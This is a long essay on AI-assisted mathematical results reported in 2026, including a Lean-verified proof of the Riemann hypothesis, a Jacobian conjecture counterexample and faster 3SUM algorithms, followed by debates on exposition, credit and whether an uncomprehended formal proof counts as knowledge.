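Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones separately. If it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N solutions, then:

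```
m · N ≤ d,   so   N ≤ d / m
```

For example, if the degree is 1,000 and the multiplicity is 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound.

This is hard to copy for ordinary whole numbers. A polynomial has a repeated zero where both it and its derivative are zero, but a whole number has no derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries, and each lift in the chain stands in for one more repetition of a zero. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts (a thousand when X is a million), a detail Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

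Experts have found his outline hard to follow. One told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". The outline identifies the family of methods, but it doesn't explain why such a long chain gives a strong enough bound.

Rubinstein has come closer to a readable account. The day after the announcement, he posted a 164-page guide to the case of the zeta function, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. Number theorists have long known that an upper bound alone can be enough for this kind of argument, because a zero off the critical line would make such sums swing too far in both directions.

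The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader can follow the last part of the argument in prose but must rely on the Lean code for the central part. Rubinstein also works through the simplest case, which involves a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate, and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

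That list matters because the proof draws on much earlier work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects first impressions of the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Terence Tao saw in it much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

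The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth. His *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* divides mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigns each Lean file to a field by its name and the names of the results in it. He measures how many fields a proof covers with an effective number, which is 2 for a proof with half its steps in each of two fields and little more than 1 for a proof with nearly all its steps in one. Of the five proofs he compares, the Riemann proof has the highest score, 12. It also has the highest share of links between fields. In 29% of the cases where one step uses another, the two steps belong to different fields.

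Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated everything automatically. He used a rougher method to assign steps to fields for two of the other proofs, those of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes result. The scores also depend on how each project names and divides its files. His map matches what Nuccio and Tao noticed, but five proofs are too few to support his broader suggestion that AI proofs range more widely than human ones.

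### A much shorter version

Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the proof quickly. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines with a reading guide.

The compact edition is less than half a percent as long as the original, and shorter than the 130,000 lines that Claude agents had needed for a graduate textbook. So most of the 17 million lines had nothing to do with the difficulty of the theorem. The fourfold difference between the two editions shows that a line count also depends on how someone writes the code.

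Rubinstein had checked the compact edition by November 26. Its 794 modules compiled, and the theorems used only the three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the five statements were the same as before, and six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run. His cluster doesn't allow comparator's sandbox, so he ran comparator without it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

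The shorter code was easier to explain, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists the explanations that had appeared by the end of the month. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of the new version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which specifies the steps still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map with links to the Lean code.

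Axiom applied the method to the extended Riemann hypothesis for families of number fields, which are number systems larger than the fractions. That result so far assumes three published theorems. It suggests that the method is useful beyond the original problem, though nobody had yet published a complete explanation of it.

### The 940-page human draft

Alpöge's announcement led to another proposed proof becoming public the same day. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked for about 12 years on *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft meant to prove the generalized hypothesis. He had started it as a graduate student at Stanford under Brian Conrad, who had been reading the manuscript closely for months.

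Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft just before he had to chair a long meeting. Vakil (2026) writes in *Hurried Announcement* that the original plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to improve the writing, and to announce the proof once enough people had looked at it. He emphasized that the proof was "all human, with no AI" and that it looked good so far. He had not checked it himself and cited his "great faith in Brian's judgement".

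About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) summarizes a list compiled by the mathematician John Baez. One key calculation appeared to be wrong, and one inference did not follow. The part that should have led to the final conclusion contained only placeholder text and did not even state the central theorem.

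Masullo responded that the draft was far from ready to circulate. He knew it had many errors and had expected to spend about a year revising it. However, he said the mathematics was finished and only the text was incomplete. Conrad said a major revision was under way.

About ninety Lean users and their coding agents then formalized the draft and found 293 statements that were false as printed, McBurnett reports. Many such errors can be easy to repair in an unfinished draft. The more serious finding was that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis implies that this step is true, but Masullo can't use that proof to justify the step without making his own argument circular. An independent proof would need a separate argument for the step.

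A number theorist could read Masullo's draft and find exactly where it failed. Readers could learn very little from Alpöge's code, but the checkers could determine within a day whether it was correct. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, who had not chosen to publish at that point, while Alpöge had a complete formal proof before he announced anything.

### First reactions

Williams writes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. The timing of the proof surprised them much more than the result. According to Zador, Tao had suggested in October that people and AI systems might make further progress around 2050. Superforecasters had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year at 10%. In 2024, Buzzard had called the idea of a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis ridiculous, but by the time of the proof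 he had written the criteria that the Lean community used to certify it.

Confidence in the proof grew as experts checked it. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expected the proof to hold up from the moment it appeared, because he considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available. Sutherland called the result "an historic moment". On November 22, the mathematician Häggström (2026) still answered the title question of *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* with "Probably". Like most mathematicians, he had to rely on experts who had double-checked the Lean code.

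None of them claimed to understand the argument. Aaronson predicted that distilling its ideas would take years and that mathematicians would not be satisfied with millions of lines of Lean. Buzzard, who helped to define what it means to check such a proof, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao ranked it as the hardest for people to absorb of three results announced that day. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling it a proof.

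The number theorists Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, and Carlo Pagano, of Concordia University, discussed what else the ideas in the proof might make possible, but Williams thought the original code was too long and too rough for anyone to tell. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) compares the proof to move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which Go professionals at first took for a mistake and later studied. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

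## From a checked proof to accepted mathematics

Lean users confirmed the Riemann proof within a day. Mathematicians will take much longer to explain it, build on it and teach it, a process Terence Tao calls digestion. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) divides the path from open problem to textbook into stages and predicts where proofs will get stuck.

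### Tao's five stages

Tao starts from the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Whenever he finds a way to meet the goal without helping mathematics, he adds a requirement. He ends up with five stages:

1. **Generation:** a person or an AI system finds a proof.
2. **Verification:** referees or a program such as Lean confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition:** someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can understand it.
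4. **Publication:** editors and referees accept it, and others begin to use it in their own work.
5. **Canonicalization:** the result enters textbooks and reference works, with the best proof available instead of the first one.

Verification is on the list because mathematicians regularly get false proofs of famous conjectures by email. Exposition is there because a computer can now verify a proof that even the people who prompted the AI for it don't understand. By August 2026, people had submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs to the online database of Erdős problems. Many had no expert to vouch for them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so.

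Canonicalization is the slowest stage, and Tao considers it the most valuable. AI systems depend on it because they learned from theories that mathematicians spent centuries reworking into a usable form.

Solving a hard problem used to lead people to develop a technique, train students in it and eventually write textbooks, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress. Tao expects it to become a poor measure when AI companies pursue solutions for their own sake.

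He also expects proofs to pile up, because speeding up one stage doesn't speed up the next. Proofs will arrive faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and readable papers faster than volunteer referees can review them. Even published results will be too numerous to work into textbooks. Autoformalization shortens the wait for verification but increases the number of unexplained verified proofs.

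OpenAI's October release, published in a single day, included 372 problems with a solution or some progress. If each problem needed two specialists for a month, roughly what the 3SUM proof described below took, the whole release would require 62 years of work for one person.

### When a proof is too well written

Tao finds the spelling and grammar of AI-written mathematics almost flawless, but he says the text often explains trivial steps at length and covers the new ones too briefly, or even obscures them. He expects this to improve with better models.

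Tao's other concern, which may grow as models improve, is that AI systems can produce text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Authors who struggled with a step usually leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times. These signs help readers see where to slow down. An AI system can remove them when it polishes the text, so that hard and routine steps look equally easy.

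Tao gives the example of a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which he covered in notes when he was young and "very frustrated". He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

That is one exceptional reader's experience, and others may have given up. But the argument doesn't require papers to be badly written, since an author can tell readers where the difficulty was by describing the false starts, as Tao recommends. AI companies could similarly publish how a model reached its proof, but Tao notes that the workings of commercial models are often a corporate secret.

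### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture was about maps defined by polynomials, which turn each point into another point. Such a map is locally invertible if, near any input, different inputs produce different outputs. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map that is locally invertible everywhere is invertible as a whole, so no two inputs anywhere share an output.

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on X that this is false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. He had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions, which fits on three lines:

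```
F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand. A longer calculation shows that the map is locally invertible everywhere. Lean users published formal checks the same day, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which presents a formal check in Isabelle.

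The formulas do not show why they work. For a map of this kind to be locally invertible, about 1,300 coefficients in the calculation must cancel, and each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Other people soon found a geometric explanation. One day after the announcement, Tao rewrote this explanation in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), using as little algebraic geometry as he could.

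His account starts from the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

```
(t − 1) · (t² − 5t + 6)
(t − 2) · (t² − 4t + 3)
(t − 3) · (t² − 3t + 2)
```

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, so it isn't invertible as a whole. But it is locally invertible wherever the two factors have no root in common. For example, if you know the linear factor's root is close to 1 and the cubic changes slightly, you can still tell which of the cubic's three roots belongs to that factor.

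One obstacle is that doubling one factor and halving the other gives the same product. Tao removes this freedom with a condition that also keeps the roots apart. He then restricts the map to three dimensions, where the allowed pairs form a curved space. With the right restriction, a polynomial change of coordinates turns this space into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation, but says he has no "completely satisfactory" geometric explanation. His account thus reduces about 1,300 apparent coincidences to a few.

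Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, also tried to make sense of the formulas. They found simple properties that explain which terms appear, but left explaining the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients too. The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

Max Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, doesn't accept Tao's account as an example of human digestion. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), he calls it a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao describes a smaller role for AI, writing that he discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm several calculations.

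### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to 0, as −7, 1 and 6 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points. Textbook methods take about n³ steps.

For decades nobody lowered either exponent, and most experts came to believe that nobody could. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (November 2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier, in which its author also believed that neither could be lowered. Researchers had also used these beliefs as evidence about other problems. If a faster method for some problem would also speed up 3SUM, they took this as a sign that no such method existed.

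*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Any improvement in the exponent is enough to refute them, but the practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the steps.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, in 16 million tokens of output with no human input. In September 2026, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They worked on their paper for at most five weeks, also using the public version of Claude, and posted it on October 5.

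The paper keeps the core of Claude's algorithm but changes much of the rest. Claude had found its own way to connect part of the argument to 3SUM and APSP, but the paper uses connections that researchers had already published. It also shows that the algorithms for whole numbers need no random choices, and extends the method to questions that arrive one at a time. Anthropic had the main results formalized in Lean only after the paper was finished.

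Because they knew the field, they could also explain what had been missing. They had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude's algorithm uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which happens to suit the task. They also point out that the field's old arguments for hardness can now be used to find faster algorithms. If a proof shows that a faster method for another problem would speed up 3SUM, anyone who finds that method can use the proof to speed up 3SUM.

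Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a simpler argument with weaker exponents. The task at its centre is to calculate selected entries of a product of two tables of numbers. In the smallest case, an entry has the form p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and choose any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Then for j = 1, 2 and 3:

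```
(xₗ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ = (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ     (with xₗ = x₁)
```

If we add the three equations, the terms x₁qⱼ cancel because the q's sum to 0, and the terms pⱼqⱼ add up to the entry we want. Subtracting (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) removes the rest.

This takes seven multiplications, while the direct method takes two. But the x's and y's can be chosen freely, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the six products on the left is used for k different entries. With k = 81, calculating every entry takes about 1.07 multiplications per entry. They apply the rule repeatedly to larger tables and compute only what the selected entries need.

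Karingula and Lovett also relied on AI. A swarm of agents from Karingula's company explored possible simplifications, and the two developed the proof with ChatGPT and Codex.

### Three results of November 20

The Riemann hypothesis was one of three AI-assisted results announced on the same day, all of which have Lean proofs. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed them "in decreasing order of how 'digested'" they were.

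| Result | People | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations | Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster, Matei Coiculescu | A readable paper |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations | Alpöge, Buckmaster | A rough paper with a clear strategy |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Lean code only |

The Euler equations describe a fluid without internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations include it. Both new proofs show that a smooth flow can blow up with no outside force. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force in September, most experts had the version without one in mind.

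Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof for the Euler equations with a force on September 8. In a post that day, Tao (2026) wrote that they had spent the past few weeks reworking arguments with significant AI input into an acceptable form, and that outside events had made them release the work far too early. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him by phone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Ten weeks later, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu had written a readable proof for the equations without the force.

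The Navier–Stokes paper still needs to be written up properly, but experts can follow its plan because they had expected a proof of this kind. The authors used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it.

Tao expected that mathematicians would need some time to digest the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he saw an advantage in having a human author they could ask. Alpöge worked on all three results, so a human author doesn't guarantee a readable proof.

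Torres summarizes a prediction by Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept the proof once the code had passed its checks, even if nobody understood it yet. They would then rely on the result while the exposition was still missing, which differs from the order in Tao's list.

### Whether AI can do the explaining

The First Proof project provides some of the best evidence on whether AI systems can write good proofs for human readers. Working mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but whose solutions have never been online, and AI systems try to solve them. Tao's essay summarizes the second batch, in which four AI systems tried ten problems using models available to the public by May 28, 2026. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition.

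Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. So AI systems can sometimes write research proofs that satisfy an expert. Computing costs ranged from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

A problem counted as solved if any one of the four systems passed, so someone who relied on a single system could get worse results. The combined grade also doesn't show whether the other solutions failed because of the mathematics or the writing. A referee can find a proof clear without learning which parts of it are difficult.

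Weinreich objects to the project taking money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose systems it evaluated. The directors were unpaid, but some of the money went to research grants for the referees. He objects to how this looks to the public and gives no example of a wrong grade.

OpenAI's October manuscripts were much harder to read. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no feasible method can get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard one does. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, quotes her first impression that the manuscript felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and name-dropped a lot of earlier work. He wrote the day after the release that apparently almost none of the proofs had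 been understood yet. The manuscripts may have been harder to read because their problems were harder than First Proof's.

People have had more success when they direct the AI's explanations themselves, as Karingula and Lovett did, and as Michael Rubinstein did with his guide to the Riemann proof. Tao wants to encourage this. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), he invited his blog readers to use AI to better understand a recent argument in number theory by studying it through an older, related problem.

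Weinreich thinks that even this misses the point, because mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it up themselves. He compares them to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, without understanding either game. The comparison fits someone who only passes on a model's text, but not Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who found a better route through the literature and proved more than they had received.

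AI can also help with the last of Tao's stages, the one he considers least suited to AI. Taylor says his colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a reusable Lean library for Banach lattices, a branch of analysis, and had the core theory in place within two months. But mathematicians had already settled what the core theory was. Taylor believes people still gain the deepest understanding of a theorem by formalizing it themselves to Mathlib's standard, because they have to find the best way to state and prove it.

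### New rules and institutions

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics came out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands and appeared in June 2026, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It has 23 recommendations. Tao quotes several of those for individual mathematicians, who should:

- "Transparently disclose the use of automated tools", in a separate section of each paper.
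- Make refereeing easier by giving precise references and "providing formal proofs where feasible and appropriate".
- Keep credit and responsibility with people, not automated systems.
- Look for the sources that made a result possible, and if they can't attribute it properly, "state this explicitly in the publication".

The 3SUM paper shows that these recommendations can conflict. Alman and Vassilevska Williams take full responsibility for the text and describe in detail how they used AI. To do so honestly, they had to write that Claude discovered the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with giving credit only to people. Weinreich objects that the declaration is voluntary and leaves signatories a lot of room for interpretation.

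Tao proposes a stricter test, under which authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. He would treat a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it. By this standard, the Riemann proof was not ready for a journal in November. His list of useful new projects includes Mathematical Discourse, a peer-reviewed journal of research talks on video, and Palomar, a registry of formalized proofs.

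He also thinks journals could use AI to screen out submissions with poor verification, missing attributions or incoherent writing, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. Human referees would still make the final decision. Mathlib already works similarly, since Lean checks every proof but people decide what enters the library. However, Mathlib has few reviewers, and the Fermat proof alone is larger than the whole library.

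Other groups formed within weeks of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement on September 8. Weinreich lists three responses:

- On September 9, more than 100 mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics to protect their profession from AI. It had about 700 members later that month.
- On September 11, a group of Fields medallists described a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. About 8,000 people endorsed their statement.
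- On September 21, nine leading mathematicians set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence to guide the companies.

In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to draft recommendations. *Proofs and Prompts* (Harvard CMSA summit organizers, 2026) lists working groups on publishing, formalization, open-source tools, coordinated action and cooperation with AI companies.

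### Disputes over credit

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement started a debate about how to divide credit, including between people and machines. The research teams also had a dispute. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster's accusations of "skulduggery" somewhat overshadowed the result. Buckmaster published his complaint with the proofs that he and Alpöge had hurried to release.

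In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Tao (2026) begins his account of Alpöge and Buckmaster's results by crediting the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that they built on. An expert in the field can make such a connection easily, but AI-written papers often don't relate their results to earlier work.

The Jacobian counterexample raised a different problem, because a model may have learned from a draft whose author never meant to publish it. In September, theHigherGeometer quoted a statement about a paper related to the conjecture. Its third author said that an unfinished version had been public since January 2025 without their knowledge, and that they believed AI models later took it in. The statement doesn't establish that Fable used the draft to find the counterexample. AI also helped the author, because a model's comparison of the two papers exposed a typo in one of the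 theorems.

### Whether to release results in bulk

People work on famous problems partly for the methods they hope to develop. On September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem to explain how an AI solution could hold a field back. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer would change little in practice. He worried that a solution generated mostly by AI could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Once a proof exists, nobody can be the first to find one, and people have less reason to look for a better one. A release of hundreds of solutions could have this effect on many problems at once.

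It also leaves fewer readers for each manuscript. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew are less than half a percent of its October release, but that count includes only mistakes found within a day, when people had read very little of the material.

But if a company kept a true result secret, people would go on spending years on a question the company could settle publicly at any moment. Had the 3SUM result stayed secret, they would also have gone on treating a false hypothesis as evidence that other problems were hard. According to Aaronson, OpenAI released its results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

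Public release also lets outsiders start explaining and simplifying the proofs. Rubinstein posted his first guide to the Riemann proof one day after Alpöge released the code, and Karingula and Lovett simplified the 3SUM argument in just nine days. In these cases, a published solution gave people a reason to look for a better one. But these results were unusually prominent, and most of OpenAI's 372 problems are unlikely to attract as much attention.

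Anthropic's handling of 3SUM was a compromise. Readers got a good paper together with the result, and the rest of the field waited only a few weeks. But the company decided who saw the proof first, and it would have trouble finding two willing specialists for each of several hundred results.

Tao would like mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing. Weinreich doubts that checking large numbers of AI-generated papers will ever carry much prestige, and says it "sounds boring". He suggests that anyone who shows they understand a paper as well as its author should be able to become its co-owner, even after publication. This would reward people for studying existing proofs, but it would be slow, since explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can take an entire graduate course.

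## Whether a proof nobody understands adds to knowledge

Landymore reports that the day after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in it. Nobody could yet say why the hypothesis was true. A published proof used to settle at once whether we know that a theorem is true, whether we understand why, and whether mathematics has advanced. With a proof nobody understands, we have to answer these questions separately.

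Kevin Buzzard gave Fortune (2026) an example of the difference between knowing and understanding. A calculator shows that 131 × 137 is 17,947. But Buzzard can reject an answer of four million without using a calculator, because the product of any two odd numbers is odd. To understand something, he says, is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could work out the result again from the idea.

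### Tymoczko's argument

Philosophers have debated what a computer can contribute to mathematical knowledge since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. It must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, but a computer checked that none of them can occur in a smallest map, so no such map exists. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, trace the strategy to Alfred Kempe, who thought in 1879 that four cases were enough.

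In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof meant changing the concept of proof. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof convinces people, they can formalize it, and it is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check it.
2. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
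3. Anyone who accepts it relies on the computer, and our confidence in computers comes from experience with them.
4. We therefore know the theorem a posteriori (partly from experience, like a result in physics) and not a priori (by reasoning alone).

If Tymoczko was right, mathematics uses experiments, and its theorems can be wrong in the ways that experimental results can. But as Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), he still regarded the four-colour theorem as knowledge, though of an empirical kind.

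Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "surveyable" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes for checking every step. Following the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler, they call a proof locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The five-line sandwich proof is both. The four-colour proof is not locally surveyable, but it is globally surveyable because Appel and Haken knew why checking the list would prove the theorem.

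The Riemann code is harder to defend than the proof Tymoczko wrote about, because nobody has yet been able to survey it in either sense. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) ranks proofs by how much of them a person has followed. He argues that computers did more and more of the work in the four-colour proof and later in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, but people still understood the strategy. He thinks the turning point comes when people no longer understand the strategy, regardless of how much work the computer does.

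### The replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A difficult proof by a good mathematician is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if I can't follow it, and so is a computer's proof that uses our methods. We may worry that the computer's proof contains a mistake, but that doesn't make it a new kind of proof.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also relies on experience, such as having been careful in the past. By Tymoczko's reasoning, much of traditional mathematics would be empirical too.

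Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion more thoroughly, starting with the role of memory. By the last page of a long proof, readers rely on remembering that the lemma on the first page held. We don't usually count this as relying on empirical evidence. Memory preserves the result, and the justification still comes from the original reasoning. Burge made a similar argument about relying on other people's words, and he later extended this work to computer-aided proofs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. He concluded that the output of Appel and Haken's program gives us a priori grounds for believing the theorem.

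The argument works for their program because it automated steps that people already used. Nobody can confidently say the same of a language model. Duede and Davey therefore argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that a model's output can't by itself give us a priori knowledge in this way. They think it can if we attach a proof checker that automates human methods of checking, even when the model is opaque and nobody could survey the proof. Claude and Lean's kernel fit this description well, though the paper predates the Riemann proof by more than two years.

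Philosophers still disagree about whether computer-assisted proofs can give a priori knowledge. Mark McEvoy argued in *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* that none of the arguments against a priori status works, but *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* argues that his defence fails. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the knowledge is a posteriori, yet thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. The dispute is about what kind of justification such a proof gives, so Tymoczko, Teller, Burge and Prawitz could all agree that we would know the Riemann hypothesis is true, as long as the checkers worked.

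Even on Tymoczko's view, checking a proof by computer is very different from testing a conjecture on examples. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations covered finitely many zeros, while the checkers used a finite calculation to check an argument about all the zeros.

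### What mathematicians already take on trust

Most mathematicians have never checked most of the long proofs they rely on. In *The Four Color Theorem*, Richard Lipton (2009) wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had told him about helping with the programming, and he admired Haken for saying that earlier mathematicians had done four-fifths of the work. "Someone like that deserves to be right," he concluded. Lipton also co-wrote *The Industrialization of Noise*, which argues against trusting Lean.

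Habit affects what people trust. Secco and Pereira report Appel's recollection that an early talk at Berkeley about the proof of the four-color theorem divided the audience by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

Moradifam (2026) notes in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematicians accept and use the classification of finite simple groups, although they expect no individual to hold the whole proof in mind. The theorem is therefore a test case for the principle that we should accept only what we can follow. If knowing a theorem required following its proof, hardly anyone would know the classification, or much else outside their own field.

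De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians must trust one another in practice, but they argue that proof is special because anyone can, in principle, check it without relying on anyone's word. A Lean proof offers something similar. Appel wrote in 1984 that any reader with doubts could program the calculations again and run them, and he called the result an "easily replicable proof". People who rerun the Riemann check have to trust a program, though not Alpöge or Anthropic, and they learn only that the proof is correct.

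### The case that a certificate is enough

Those who think a checked proof needs nothing more can appeal to the standard definition in logic. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls how David Hilbert defined a proof about a century ago, as a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones:

```
Aⱼ
Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ
————————
Aᵢ
```

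Lean's proof terms differ in form but serve the same purpose. Under such a definition, the Riemann code is a proof, and an ordinary journal article is only a sketch of one.

Many philosophers and mathematicians hold a related view of journal articles, which *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) calls the Standard View. In Jeremy Avigad's version, an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal derivation, and a good informal proof convinces us because it reliably indicates that such a derivation exists. Jody Azzouni adds that this explains why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct. If they are right, once a derivation is available for anyone to check, nobody needs an article as evidence that it exists.

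Such a certificate is also useful because mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold unconditionally. One of them bounds the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Nobody has counted the primes below 10⁴⁰, but the estimate of about 1.1 × 10³⁸ is now guaranteed to be off by less than 3.7 × 10²⁰, so roughly its first 17 digits are reliable.

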